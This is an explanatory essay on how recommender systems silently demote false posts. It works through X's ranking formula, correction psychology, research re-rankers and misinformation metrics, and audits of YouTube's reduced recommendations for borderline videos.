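# Recommendation systems that demote false content without warning users

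## How silent demotion could leave false beliefs in place

Social media sites, video platforms and search engines use recommenders, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. When a company judges a post to be false or doubtful, it can leave the post on the site but demote it, showing it lower, less often or not at all in recommendations. Many writers call this downranking. Demotion is appealing partly because it avoids the dispute over free speech. Anyone may still publish the post or look it up, but nobody has a right to have it recommended. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, count demotion among the measures that platforms use most. They add that researchers have studied it little, because companies seldom let outsiders see the data.

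Demotion is silent when the company doesn't tell viewers that it has flagged a post, or why. People who still come across the post see it as they would any other, and people who saw it earlier aren't told it was flagged. Both groups may go on believing the claim. But a demoted post also has fewer viewers, so it can mislead fewer people. To weigh these effects, it helps to know how a recommender works and how soon after a post appears the company demotes it.

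### How a recommender orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can describe it in more detail than most feeds. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages that run when a user opens the feed. Sourcing gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't. Ranking scores each candidate. Filtering, which happens both before and after ranking, removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that the platform has flagged as unsafe. Mixing then combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

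The score is a forecast of what the user will do. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will react to the post in a certain way, such as liking, reposting or replying to it, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. In the 2023 version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. If a user had a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying to it, those reactions would add 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 to its score. X has since changed the weights (the reply weight it published in August 2026 is 5.0), but it still adds up the weighted probabilities. According to the documentation for its code (X, 2026), the predicted chances that the user will block or mute the author, or report the post, have negative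 weights and so lower the score.

That sum does not measure truth, because a reply that calls the post a lie still counts as a reply. Exposure means only that the platform has shown an item to a user, and engagement covers the clicks, likes, comments and shares that may follow, but neither means that the user believes the item.

Li and Gao give a reason to think that the weighted sum favours dubious material. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Since a weighted sum lets quick likes and reposts make up for missing replies, a dubious post can rise in the ranking without many people replying to dispute it. However, Li and Gao judged credibility by the reputation of the linked site, so a true story on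 a disreputable site also counts as low-credibility.

Demotion can enter this process as a filter or as a cut in the score. X's code already applies such a cut to posts from accounts the user does not follow, multiplying their scores by 0.75 by default, although Bekavac and Mayer note that the live system may use another value. If a platform multiplied the score of a flagged post by 0.2, the score of the post in the example would fall from 0.205 to 0.041. The post would not necessarily lose 80% of its views, because views also depend on the posts it competes with. A slight cut may be enough to push a post out of a feed with hundreds of strong candidates, while a heavily demoted post may still appear in a feed with few. A company that announces a demotion therefore reveals little about exposure unless it also reports views.

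Outsiders can rarely work out that figure themselves. Even in X's unusually open release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The components that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect.

### Flags, and the four responses

Before a platform can demote a false post, it needs a flag, an internal mark that an item or its source is false or doubtful. Users may or may not see this flag. Johansson and colleagues describe several ways to produce one. Professional fact-checkers can examine a claim, users can report a post, or groups of lay raters can judge a story or its publisher. Software can also match new posts against claims that fact-checkers have already examined, or guess from an article's wording whether it is false. The review cites an average accuracy of 86% for a matching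 system from 2022 and 88% for a wording-based one from 2020. Both figures are old, but they illustrate a trade-off. Software can handle a volume of posts that human checkers cannot, but it judges less carefully and makes thousands of errors when it runs on millions of posts.

Delay matters a good deal because feeds favour new posts. Li and Gao point out that when X recommends a fresh post, no verdict on its claim exists yet. One filter in X's code removes posts more than 48 hours old, though age limits vary with how a post enters the feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code X released in August 2026. Still, a flag that takes three days may well arrive when X has almost stopped recommending the post.

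Once it has a flag, a platform that keeps the post up can do nothing, demote it, label it, or demote and label it together. A label is a visible notice on an item that it is false, disputed or lacking context. A stricter form is the interstitial, a warning screen that the user must click through before seeing the item. An information panel is looser, since it concerns a topic and sits on a page without belonging to any one item. (Platforms can also delete the post, but that is a different policy with its own objections.)

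*A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) sorts these measures partly by how much users notice them. It ranks labels high and demotion low, because demotion works in the background. Platforms can combine the two, as in Reddit's "quarantine", which puts a warning page in front of a community and keeps it out of search results and recommendations.

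Demotion is still silent if only the post's author is notified. In August 2026, X began rolling out a tool that lets people who post regularly download a file of the marks X has placed on their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The tool addresses authors' long-standing complaint about hidden limits on their reach, but readers of the posts learn nothing from it.

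### The case against silence

Demotion affects only future exposure to a false claim, so it does not help people who already believe the claim or who will encounter it somewhere the recommender does not control. If nobody else corrects these people, they keep the belief.

Silent demotion could leave early viewers with false beliefs, because they saw the post without a warning while the recommender was still promoting it. A label added to the post later would hardly help them either. X's feed filters out posts that a user has already seen, so early viewers will seldom see the post there again. Sending those viewers a message could help, and a few platforms have tried such alerts.

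Some people reach a demoted post without a recommendation, because a friend sends them a link or they follow the account that posted it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that X applies to posts from strangers but skips for posts from accounts the user follows, so X can drop a post from one person's feed and still show it to a follower. Those checks concern spam and safety, so they aren't evidence of how X treats false claims, but the same design would be natural for any platform. It would leave false posts visible to the author's followers, who presumably trust the author more than strangers do. If the platform labels other false posts, these viewers may take the missing label as a sign that this one passed a check, which *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) calls the implied truth effect.

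Other people pick up the false belief somewhere else, such as from a relative or the radio, or work it out for themselves. Wittenberg and Berinsky stress in *Misinformation and Its Correction* that even people who have met only true information can form false beliefs, through bias or a misreading. Demoting a post cannot correct beliefs formed in these ways, but a label on the post might, if the person saw it.

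*Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention* (2017) models the spread of false and true stories as two random processes on a network, and asks which users a platform should encourage to share true ones. One goal it considers is minimising the number of people who saw fake news but never saw real news. Silent demotion can slow the growth of that number but cannot reduce it, because it sends real news to nobody. A later survey, *Combating Fake News* (2019), suggests the more direct remedy of removing the false story and recommending true news to the users who saw it. A platform whose feed skips posts that users have already seen would not need to guess who those users are, since it depends on some record of what each user has seen.

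### The case for keeping the claim out of sight

Silent demotion therefore fails some people, but there is a serious argument that labels would not serve the public better. The surest way to prevent a false belief is to keep people from ever seeing the claim. They then need no correction, and cannot vaguely remember the claim a month later after forgetting the correction. On this view, a platform that can either warn viewers about a post or keep them from seeing it should keep them from seeing it. Two findings from psychology are relevant, and neither wholly supports one side.

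The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. In the usual experiment, people read a set of statements and later rate the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Wittenberg and Berinsky report that Fazio and colleagues (2015) found people tended to rate the repeated statements as truer even when they had prior knowledge of the subject. The standard explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, that this ease feels like familiarity, and that people treat familiarity as a sign of accuracy. Political loyalty gives little protection, since Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found the effect whether or not the statements suited participants' politics.

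If repeated exposure to a false claim does harm of its own, demotion can help even people who saw the claim before it was flagged, by sparing them further encounters with it. The premise that demotion gives these early viewers nothing is therefore slightly too strong. However, they benefit only if the platform also finds and demotes the copies and rewordings through which a popular claim usually spreads.

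The same effect seems to be a weak objection to labels, even though a correction has to repeat the claim. Psychologists did worry that this repetition could make corrections backfire. Wittenberg and Berinsky describe studies in which people given a list of myths and facts soon mistook the myths for facts, but also experiments in which a retraction worked better when it reminded readers of the original claim. Drawing on later research, Johansson and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that debunking backfires.

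The better objection comes from the continued influence effect, in which a claim can go on shaping a person's reasoning after a correction. Most experiments on it use some version of a warehouse fire story that goes back to Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) and Johnson and Seifert (1994). Participants read a series of short messages, as if following breaking news. An early message blames the fire on volatile chemicals in a closet. Some participants, chosen at random, later read that the closet was empty. Even people who correctly recall this retraction still use the chemicals when they reason about the fire.

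Wittenberg and Berinsky give two explanations for why false beliefs can survive a correction. The first is that people build a mental model of the event, and a bare retraction leaves that model without a cause. Corrections that supply another cause do tend to work better. The second is that the claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. Under both explanations, a short notice such as "false" should work poorly, because it supplies no alternative and is easy to forget.

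Wittenberg and Berinsky acknowledge that the warehouse experiments differ from a social media feed. The story is fictional, the same source often gives both the claim and the retraction, and the time between them does not resemble real life, where a correction may come at once or weeks later. But the results were no more encouraging when Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of a real political rumour, that US health care reform would create "death panels". After a week, people who had read a correction were no more likely to reject the rumour than people in the control group.

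The psychology therefore favours demotion for people who have not yet seen the claim. Once someone has seen it, it is too late for prevention, and a correction that reduces the belief partly and temporarily is better than none. The dispute is largely about how many people are in each group and how strongly each measure affects them.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that N = 1,000,000 people would see a false post if the platform did nothing, and that a share s = 0.6 of them see it before the flag. Demotion cuts later views by a share d = 0.8. (This is not unrealistic, since Johansson and colleagues cite a 2018 claim by Facebook that demotion cut future views of posts rated false by more than 80% on average.) An unwarned viewer comes to believe the claim with probability b = 0.3. A label cuts that probability by a share l = 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.21. People who never see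 the post do not believe the claim.

With no action, there are Nb = 300,000 believers. A label helps only the later viewers, so the number falls to Nb[s + (1 − s)(1 − l)] = 264,000. Demotion also works only on later viewers, but it removes most of them from the audience, so the number falls to Nb[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)] = 204,000. With both measures, the last term becomes (1 − s)(1 − d)(1 − l), and 196,800 believers remain. If the platform also sends a correction that reaches half of the early viewers and works as well as the label, the total drops to 169,800.

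| Response | Believers among early viewers | Believers among later viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 180,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Label | 180,000 | 84,000 | 264,000 |
| Demotion | 180,000 | 24,000 | 204,000 |
| Label and demotion | 180,000 | 16,800 | 196,800 |
| Label, demotion and a correction to half the early viewers | 153,000 | 16,800 | 169,800 |

In this example, demotion leaves 60,000 fewer people believing the false claim than the label does. The difference is Nb(1 − s)(d − l), so for any s below 1, demotion does better whenever it removes a larger share of views than the label removes of belief. The label would have to cut belief by more than 80% to do better here. On this point the defenders of demotion are right, even when demotion is silent.

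The first column supports the critics. Of the 204,000 people who believe the claim after silent demotion, 180,000 saw it before the flag, and even perfect demotion would not change their minds. Adding a label to the demoted post reduces the number of believers by 7,200. Sending a correction to early viewers reduces it by 27,000, and would still do more than the label if it reached only one early viewer in seven. A faster flag would do more than either, since lowering s from 0.6 to 0.1 would leave 84,000 believers under silent demotion alone.

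The model counts each person once, so repetition has no effect, and it assumes that a correction lasts forever. It also assumes that people encounter the claim only through the post, and it ignores what they might infer from a missing label. It counts belief in a single false claim but not in true ones, so an intervention that made people doubt everything would score well. This is a real risk, since Johansson and colleagues describe a study in which a general warning about misinformation lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Many experiments therefore also measure discernment, which is how much more a person believes or shares true items than false ones.

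The most serious omission is people who believed the claim before they came to the post. Demotion hides the post, and any label on it, from most of them and leaves their belief as it was. Let p be the share of later viewers who already believe, and suppose that a label cuts their belief by the same 30%. A label alone then leaves fewer believers than demotion alone when p/(1 − p) exceeds b(d − l)/l, which is 0.5 with these numbers, so the ranking in the table reverses once more than a third of the later audience already held the belief. That is unlikely for a new hoax but quite possible for an old rumour about vaccines that circulates among people who seek such posts out. The assumption of an equal 30% is generous, however. Johansson and colleagues cite a debunking campaign that lowered belief among people who had held it weakly or moderately but not among those who had held it strongly. If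 labels work the same way, the real threshold is higher than a third.

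## Research recommenders built to avoid misinformation

The 80% cut in views in that example was an assumption. Computer scientists have designed recommenders meant to produce such cuts, and usually test them on stored data or simulated users because few of these researchers can change a live feed. Some designs estimate how credible each post is and demote the doubtful ones. Others hold back posts with traits that false posts tend to have, without judging any claims.

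### Re-ranking by credibility

A re-ranker takes the list that a recommender has already produced and changes its order. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, describe one that does not need the recommender's own scores, so it could even run as an extension in a user's browser. It looks for the order that minimises

αD − (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + q₃c₃ + …)

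D is the disturbance to the original order, measured as the total number of places the posts have moved. c₁ is the credibility of the post now in first place, and q₁ is the probability that the user sees that place. The user may stop scrolling at any point, so q shrinks by a constant factor λ with each place. If λ is 0.8, the user sees the first post with probability 0.8, the second with 0.64 and the third with 0.512. The weight α sets how much credibility the new order must gain to justify each move.

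Suppose a feed shows three posts with credibilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, in that order. The sum in brackets is 1.146. Swapping the first two posts raises it to 1.258 at a disturbance of 2, and moving the first post to the bottom instead raises it to 1.334 at a disturbance of 4. With α at 0.06, the re-ranker keeps the original order. With α at 0.05, it swaps the first two posts. With α at 0.03, it moves the first post to the bottom, which reduces the user's chance of seeing that post from 80% to 51%.

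Real batches are longer, so a post in last place is much less likely to be seen. In a batch of 50, a user with λ = 0.8, who sees about five posts a visit, will almost never reach the bottom. Re-ranking protects heavy users least, because a user with λ = 0.95 sees about 20 posts a visit and still has a nearly 8% chance of reaching the last one.

Bayiz and colleagues define a post's credibility as the probability that a random human rater would judge it not to be misinformative. They estimate this from Community Notes, in which X users explain why they think a post is or isn't misleading, and from other users' ratings of those notes. Since many posts have few notes, they add a verdict from the language model GPT-4o and count it as ten human ratings. On claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined, the model had an F1 score of 79%, a measure that balances missed cases against false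 alarms.

Bayiz and colleagues could not reproduce X's feed, so they made their own feeds by ranking recent posts by likes. In these feeds, their method came within 7% of the best possible trade-off between likes and credibility. The 7% figure shows that the method loses little by not knowing the original scores, but it doesn't measure how many fewer people would see a false post. Every post in the feeds also came from the Community Notes data, whereas most posts on X have no notes.

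The notes often contain the explanation a misled reader needs, but the re-ranker uses them only to calculate a number. A platform could show the notes as well, though the objective does not reward doing so.

### Penalising emotional content

Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, dispense with credibility scores. Their recommender is a closed-loop controller: it observes the users, picks content, lets the content affect them, and then observes them again. Each user i has a state xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 is a neutral or positive mood and 1 a highly emotional one. The user's next state is a mixture of the states of connected users, the emotional intensity u of the recommended content, and the user's own starting state, which counts for more in stubborn users. At each step the simpler version of the controller chooses the u that minimises

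Σ(xᵢ − u)² + ρnu²e^(−δa)

The first part is small when the content matches the users' mood, which stands in for engagement. The second part penalises emotional content with strength ρ, and n is the number of users. Because false stories often exploit novelty, the exponential makes the penalty fade as the content's age a increases. But Pagan and colleagues set the fading rate δ to zero in the simulations, so they tested only the penalty on emotion. The best u is then the average mood divided by 1 + ρ. If the average mood is 0.7, a controller with no penalty recommends content at 0.7, and one with ρ = 2.5 recommends content at 0.2.

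This reduces misinformation only because false statements tend to be more emotional. Pagan and colleagues had a language model score the emotional intensity of 4,000 fact-checked statements, half of them false. False statements averaged 0.537 and true ones 0.379. In a simulated network of 100 users, raising ρ from 0 to 2.5 cut the share of news that was false by about 76%. In a network of six users, one of them a stubborn extremist, it fell by about 70%. Pagan and colleagues call this a reduction in spread, but their measure is the number of false items divided by the number of all items, which does not track how stories pass from one user to the next.

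The results got slightly worse beyond ρ = 3. Pagan and colleagues think the likely cause is false statements in neutral language, which a controller that reacts to tone can miss. Such a controller would presumably also hold back an accurate but frightening report about an epidemic.

### The scoring step in X's recommender

Li and Gao came closer to a real platform by rebuilding X's 2023 ranking system from its published code. They trained it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulated what would happen if X changed only one component. They trace the advantage of low-credibility sources to the system's weighted sum, in which likes and reposts can make up for missing replies, a property they call "engagement fungibility".

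X's formula shows low-credibility sources more than a formula that required replies would, but it does not put them ahead of reputable ones. On the real platform, posts linking to low-credibility sites received on average only a third as many impressions as posts linking to high-credibility ones.

One might expect X to be able to fix this by changing the weights. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74% of them shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. What did work was a gate that multiplies the whole score by

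1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/k))

where R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the gate closes. Take two posts that both score 2.0, with θ = 1 and k = 0.5. If replies and quotes supply 1.5 of the first post's score, the gate reduces it to 1.46. If they supply only 0.7 of the second's, it falls to 0.71.

In the simulation, a threshold of 2 reduced the low-credibility share of exposure by only a relative 8% or so and did not reduce engagement. The top tenth of posts stayed the same, so people who read only the top of their feed would notice little.

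More seriously, the gate does not target false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts and found that the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the rest. A check on 851 posts with Community Notes suggested the same. Adding a text classifier made the gate demote misleading posts, but Li and Gao trained the classifier on only the 400 rated posts and present it as a proof of concept.

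Li and Gao consider it a strength that their gate does not require the platform to decide what is true. This avoids many disputes, but it also leaves the platform with no judgement about accuracy to base a warning on. The emotion controller has the same limitation. A platform that re-ranks by credibility does make such a judgement and could disclose it to users.

### What the usual measures count

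Researchers commonly compare recommenders by two measures of exposure. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, take both from Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*. Misinformation count (MC) is the share of a user's recommendations that are false. Misinformation ratio difference (MRD) is the false share of the user's past items minus the false share of the new recommendations, averaged over all users. A positive MRD means that the recommender offers people less misinformation than they consumed before. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so that a negative value is good.)

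A hypothetical user has shared 20 articles, eight of them false, and believes all eight. The false share of this history is 0.4. The table gives the scores for three possible lists of ten recommendations.

| Recommendations | MC | MRD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 false, 7 true on other subjects | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 true on other subjects | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 true on other subjects, 2 debunking stories the user shared | 0 | 0.4 |

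The second list gets the best possible score on both measures for this user, but none of its articles is about the eight false stories, so the user has no new reason to doubt them. If every user received such a list, both averages would be the best possible and every false belief would remain. The third list might change the user's mind about two of the stories, but it scores no better than the second.

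A recommender can reach MRD's maximum score of 1 only if everything in every user's history was false and nothing in the new recommendation lists is. It can get that score even if no one tells those users that what they consumed was false.

The measures are still useful for people who have not seen a claim before, but they are crude even as measures of exposure. Both ignore position, so they stay the same when a false post moves from first to tenth place, although a user with λ = 0.8 would then be 87% less likely to see it.

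A low count of false stories also doesn't guarantee that they spread little. Pathak and colleagues tested several common algorithms on two sets of Twitter data, one about politics and one about health. Recommending the most popular stories gave a lower count than methods that match users with similar tastes. But when they simulated what users would share, the popularity method was one of the two types that spread false stories most, probably because it recommends the same few stories to many people at once.

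### What simulated users believe

In these simulations, an "infected" user is usually one who has shared or reacted to a false story. That definition would include someone who shares a hoax to mock it but miss someone who believes it without sharing or reacting to it. Pathak and colleagues start each simulation with the users who had the story among their top ten recommendations, then let it spread to their followers. In one version, if a user follows 20 accounts, each one that shares the story has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the user to share it too.

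The models also make different assumptions about people who have already been exposed. In Pathak and colleagues' model, users stay infected until the simulation ends, whatever they see afterwards. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), users move from "susceptible" to "exposed" when they meet false content and to "infected" when they engage with it. After 40 time steps they may drop back to an earlier state, depending on whether their feed still contains misinformation. The model therefore assumes that clearing the feed cures users without any correction. Critics of silent demotion dispute that assumption, and it conflicts with the continued influence effect.

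Jakobsen and colleagues found that popularity-based recommendation did worst, with 48% of users infected on average, against 26% for content-based recommendation. This is partly because they gave false items more initial engagement than true ones. They leave the study of users with memory and changing beliefs to future work.

Pagan and colleagues' controller adapts a standard model of how opinions change, but they reinterpret the opinion as emotional intensity, so a user can become perfectly calm and still think that a vaccine is poisonous. In the 100-user network, stubbornness was at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the users were very easy to sway.

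Some simulations support demotion over labels. In *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread* (2026), measures aimed at individual users, such as warning labels and fact-check notices, had only a limited effect on how far misinformation spread through a network, even when their simulated effects were as strong as those measured in studies of real people. A label can persuade many readers while enough others still share the post to keep it spreading. This is a good reason for a platform to control what it recommends, but it has no bearing on whether the platform should also inform people who have seen the post.

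Simulated users seldom try to evade misinformation controls, though real people who spread falsehoods may. In *An Empirical Analysis of Intervention Strategies' Effectiveness for Countering Misinformation Amplification*, Pathak and Spezzano (2024) examined two additions to a recommender: circuit breakers, which slow down posts that are spreading unusually fast, and accuracy nudges, which prompt users to consider whether something is true. Both generally reduced misinformation in simulation, though the benefit depended on how many users were spreading it. In *Circumventing Misinformation Controls*, Pathak and Spezzano (2025) then studied how robust such measures are when people try to evade them. This question matters most for designs that rely on a post's traits, because an author can change those traits without making the claim any truer.

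None of these designs has had a test like the one researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, when they changed real feeds and then asked users what they believed.

### Recommending verified news to people who read the false story

*VICTOR* (Lo, Dai and colleagues, 2022) adds a module to an existing news recommender to recommend true news to people who have read a false story. The module treats the false article as a question and verified articles about the same event as the answers. It starts from the reader's usual preferences and steers the sequence of recommendations towards the verified articles. It never tells the reader that the earlier article was false.

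On stored browsing data, VICTOR delivered 6% more verified articles than the methods Lo and colleagues compared it with, and it reached over 68% of the users who had been exposed to false news. The researchers also had 165 people evaluate false news articles under one of three conditions. Those with VICTOR were shown more verified news and clicked on it more often. This is better evidence than a simulation, but readers who click on a verified article may still believe the false one.

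The approach might work, since a full article has room for an alternative explanation and a short label does not. A reader who distrusts fact-checkers may also accept an ordinary news story more readily than a warning. But if the article never mentions the false claim, readers have to notice the conflict themselves, and many will not. Lo and colleagues could have tested this by adding a condition in which the module displayed its reason for recommending the article, and then asking all the readers about the claim.

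A measure that rewards debunking would at least encourage such designs. *Misinformation in video recommendations* (Hornig, Pera and Scholtes, 2024) scores a video as 1 if it promotes misinformation, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it debunks it, then averages the scores over the list. The three lists in the table would score 0.3, 0 and −0.2, so the third would now beat the second. A second version gives more weight to higher places, so the two debunking articles would score −0.35 at the top of the list and −0.05 at the bottom.

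When Hornig and colleagues applied these measures to videos from an audit of YouTube, every algorithm they tried scored below zero, partly because the collection had twice as many debunking videos as promoting ones. Algorithms that recommend videos similar to ones the user has watched were among the best. But promoting and debunking videos cancel out in the average, so a list with two of each scores the same as a list with neither. The average also counts a video debunking a moon-landing hoax in full, even when the user's false belief is about vaccines.

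Tests of such systems on people are rare. In *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions*, Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024) reviewed 163 publications, only eight of which reported field studies. They left out work on algorithms that make posts less visible unless it included a user study, which excludes much of the research on demotion. They list one recommendation system, by Hawa and colleagues (2021), but class it as a labelling tool that people consult on request. It can help readers who already doubt a story, but those who believe the story have little reason to consult the tool.

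## YouTube's reduced recommendations for borderline videos

Most of those designs never reached a live feed, but YouTube has demoted doubtful videos since January 2019. That month it announced that it would less often recommend "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and videos that could mislead people in harmful ways. Its examples of misleading videos were those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses, claiming the earth is flat, or giving false accounts of 9/11.

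YouTube leaves these videos on the site, where anyone can search for them, and may still recommend them to the channel's subscribers. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content, and it began with a very small set of videos in the United States. By March 2021, according to a later YouTube page on harmful content, it had extended the policy to every market where it operates.

### How ratings become a demotion

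YouTube pays outside evaluators to rate some videos under public guidelines, rather than sending each doubtful video to a fact-checker. According to YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, up to nine evaluators give an opinion on each of these videos, and some critical subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for medical treatments. The company then trains machine-learning models on the evaluators' consensus, and the models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

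A model of this kind predicts how the evaluators would rate a video they have never watched. The evaluators judge more than whether the claims are true. YouTube's current help page lists the expertise and reputation of the speaker or channel, the main topic, and whether the video delivers what it promises. A false video on a respected channel could therefore score higher than an accurate one by an obscure speaker.

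YouTube's models make a prediction about a whole video, and in most cases nobody has written down which statement in it is wrong. A warning based on the prediction alone could tell viewers little more than that the video is probably unreliable, and would offer no alternative account to replace the false one. By contrast, when fact-checkers rate a claim false, they write an explanation that a platform can attach to the post.

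The models are also weakest when a claim is new. In *Inside Responsibility*, a YouTube post from February 2022, Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, explained that there was already an archive of videos about old conspiracy theories on which to train the models. A new rumour has few examples, which adds to the delay before YouTube demotes videos about it.

### What viewers are told

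When someone opens a flat-earth video from a shared link, a search or a subscription, YouTube plays it as usual and doesn't disclose on the page that it has stopped recommending the video. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) criticised this lack of disclosure in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, and added that the uploader has no way of knowing about the demotion either.

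He might see an information panel, which gives a few lines of background from an independent source, with a link, on a topic that attracts misinformation, such as the moon landing. YouTube places these panels above search results or below videos. Google, which owns YouTube, says in its March 2026 report to the EU that they appear "regardless of what opinions or perspectives are expressed" in a video. A NASA documentary and a video calling the landing a hoax can therefore carry the same panel, so a viewer can't use it to tell which video to doubt.

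A panel can still contradict a video in substance. YouTube has shown basic scientific information about the measles vaccine under videos urging parents to skip it. A viewer who reads the panel and notices the conflict gets something close to a correction. But YouTube adds panels based on a video's topic and demotes videos based on the models' rating, so a borderline video on a subject outside YouTube's list of topics gets no panel. Google estimates that panels appeared about 5 billion times in the EU in the second half of 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how many people read them.

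### The company's 70% figure

In December 2019, YouTube reported that its changes had cut US watch time of borderline and harmfully misleading videos by an average of 70%. The figure covers only watch time that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It compares the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the time when YouTube first took action that January.

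The figure excludes all other countries and any viewing that began with a search, a link from another site, an embedded player or a subscription. YouTube did not publish the number of hours behind the percentage or a list of the videos, so outsiders could not check the figure directly. YouTube's own system also classifies videos as borderline, so a misleading video that the system missed would presumably not appear in the total.

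How much the total watch time of these videos fell depends on how much of it came through the recommendations that YouTube counted. If those recommendations had supplied 60% of the total, and watch time from other routes had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 42%. If they had supplied 30%, it would have fallen by 21%. Most of the viewers who remain after such a cut searched, subscribed or followed a link, and some of them probably already believed the claim.

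YouTube later set a goal of keeping views of borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%. It does not say what this is a percentage of, but presumably it is all views on the site. YouTube is so large that even a small fraction of a percent is a great many views.

### What auditors found in 2019 and 2020

The first large independent check broadly supported the company's account. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected more than 8 million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. Every day they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a text classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory.

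Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of these recommendations in late 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. This drop of about 70% is close to YouTube's figure, although Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations and YouTube counted watch time.

The result looks weaker when popular videos count for more. Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared next to, because recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. By that measure, the conspiracy share peaked at about 6%, fell until May 2019 and then rose again. At the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy. Some of that fall might have happened without the policy, since the announcement came shortly after a boom in such videos.

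Much of the change seems to have varied by channel. Ten channels that together had supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, together rose from under 0.5% to 25%, and most of the five mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. YouTube also seemed to treat topics differently. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommended videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, which were the examples YouTube itself had given, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. They found many about aliens, prophecies and QAnon. They concluded that YouTube could detect such videos well and that its policy determined which ones it demoted.

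About 78% of the videos the researchers' classifier marked as conspiratorial actually were, and it identified 86% of all the conspiratorial videos. It gave more weight to viewers' comments than to anything in the videos, and it sometimes misclassified debunking videos as conspiracy videos, though the researchers adjusted their estimates for this error. A larger limitation is that they collected recommendations without logging in or keeping a viewing history, so their numbers describe what YouTube recommends to people with no viewing history. A regular viewer of conspiracy videos would see more of them.

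### Audits with a viewing history

Later audits tried to cover those regular viewers. A Slovak group built bots that posed as viewers, first for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) and then for a study by Srba and colleagues, described in Discover's *How to Burst A Filter Bubble*. In the second study, the bots looked for videos promoting and debunking five false theories, and the researchers' software evaluated about 17,000 videos. Watching misinformation led to recommendations of more of it. Srba and colleagues found about as much misinformation as earlier studies had, which suggests that YouTube's efforts had achieved little for people who already watched such material.

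In the same audit, when the bots watched debunking videos, the misinformation in their recommendations fell in almost every case. A recommender that follows a viewer's history can therefore reduce exposure to false material as well as increase it. But the viewer has to choose a debunking video first, and someone who has had no warning has little reason to look for one.

*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) reports an audit of YouTube videos about the 2020 US election. Ninety-nine volunteers installed a browser extension that collected search results for 88 queries and followed the "up next" suggestions from 45 videos. The search results contained more videos opposing election misinformation than supporting it, but people who started from a video supporting the false claims were still shown a small number of similar ones in the suggestions that followed. The audit is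 only partly a test of demotion, because in December 2020 YouTube had begun deleting videos with false claims about the election.

In the newest study, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) ran 100 automated browsers without Google accounts. After the browsers visited articles on other sites that PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims. The increase was 0.0134 in cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, where identical texts score 1. It did not appear in a browser that blocks tracking. This preliminary result does not show that YouTube recommended more falsehoods, because the change is tiny and a video that debunks a claim also resembles it.

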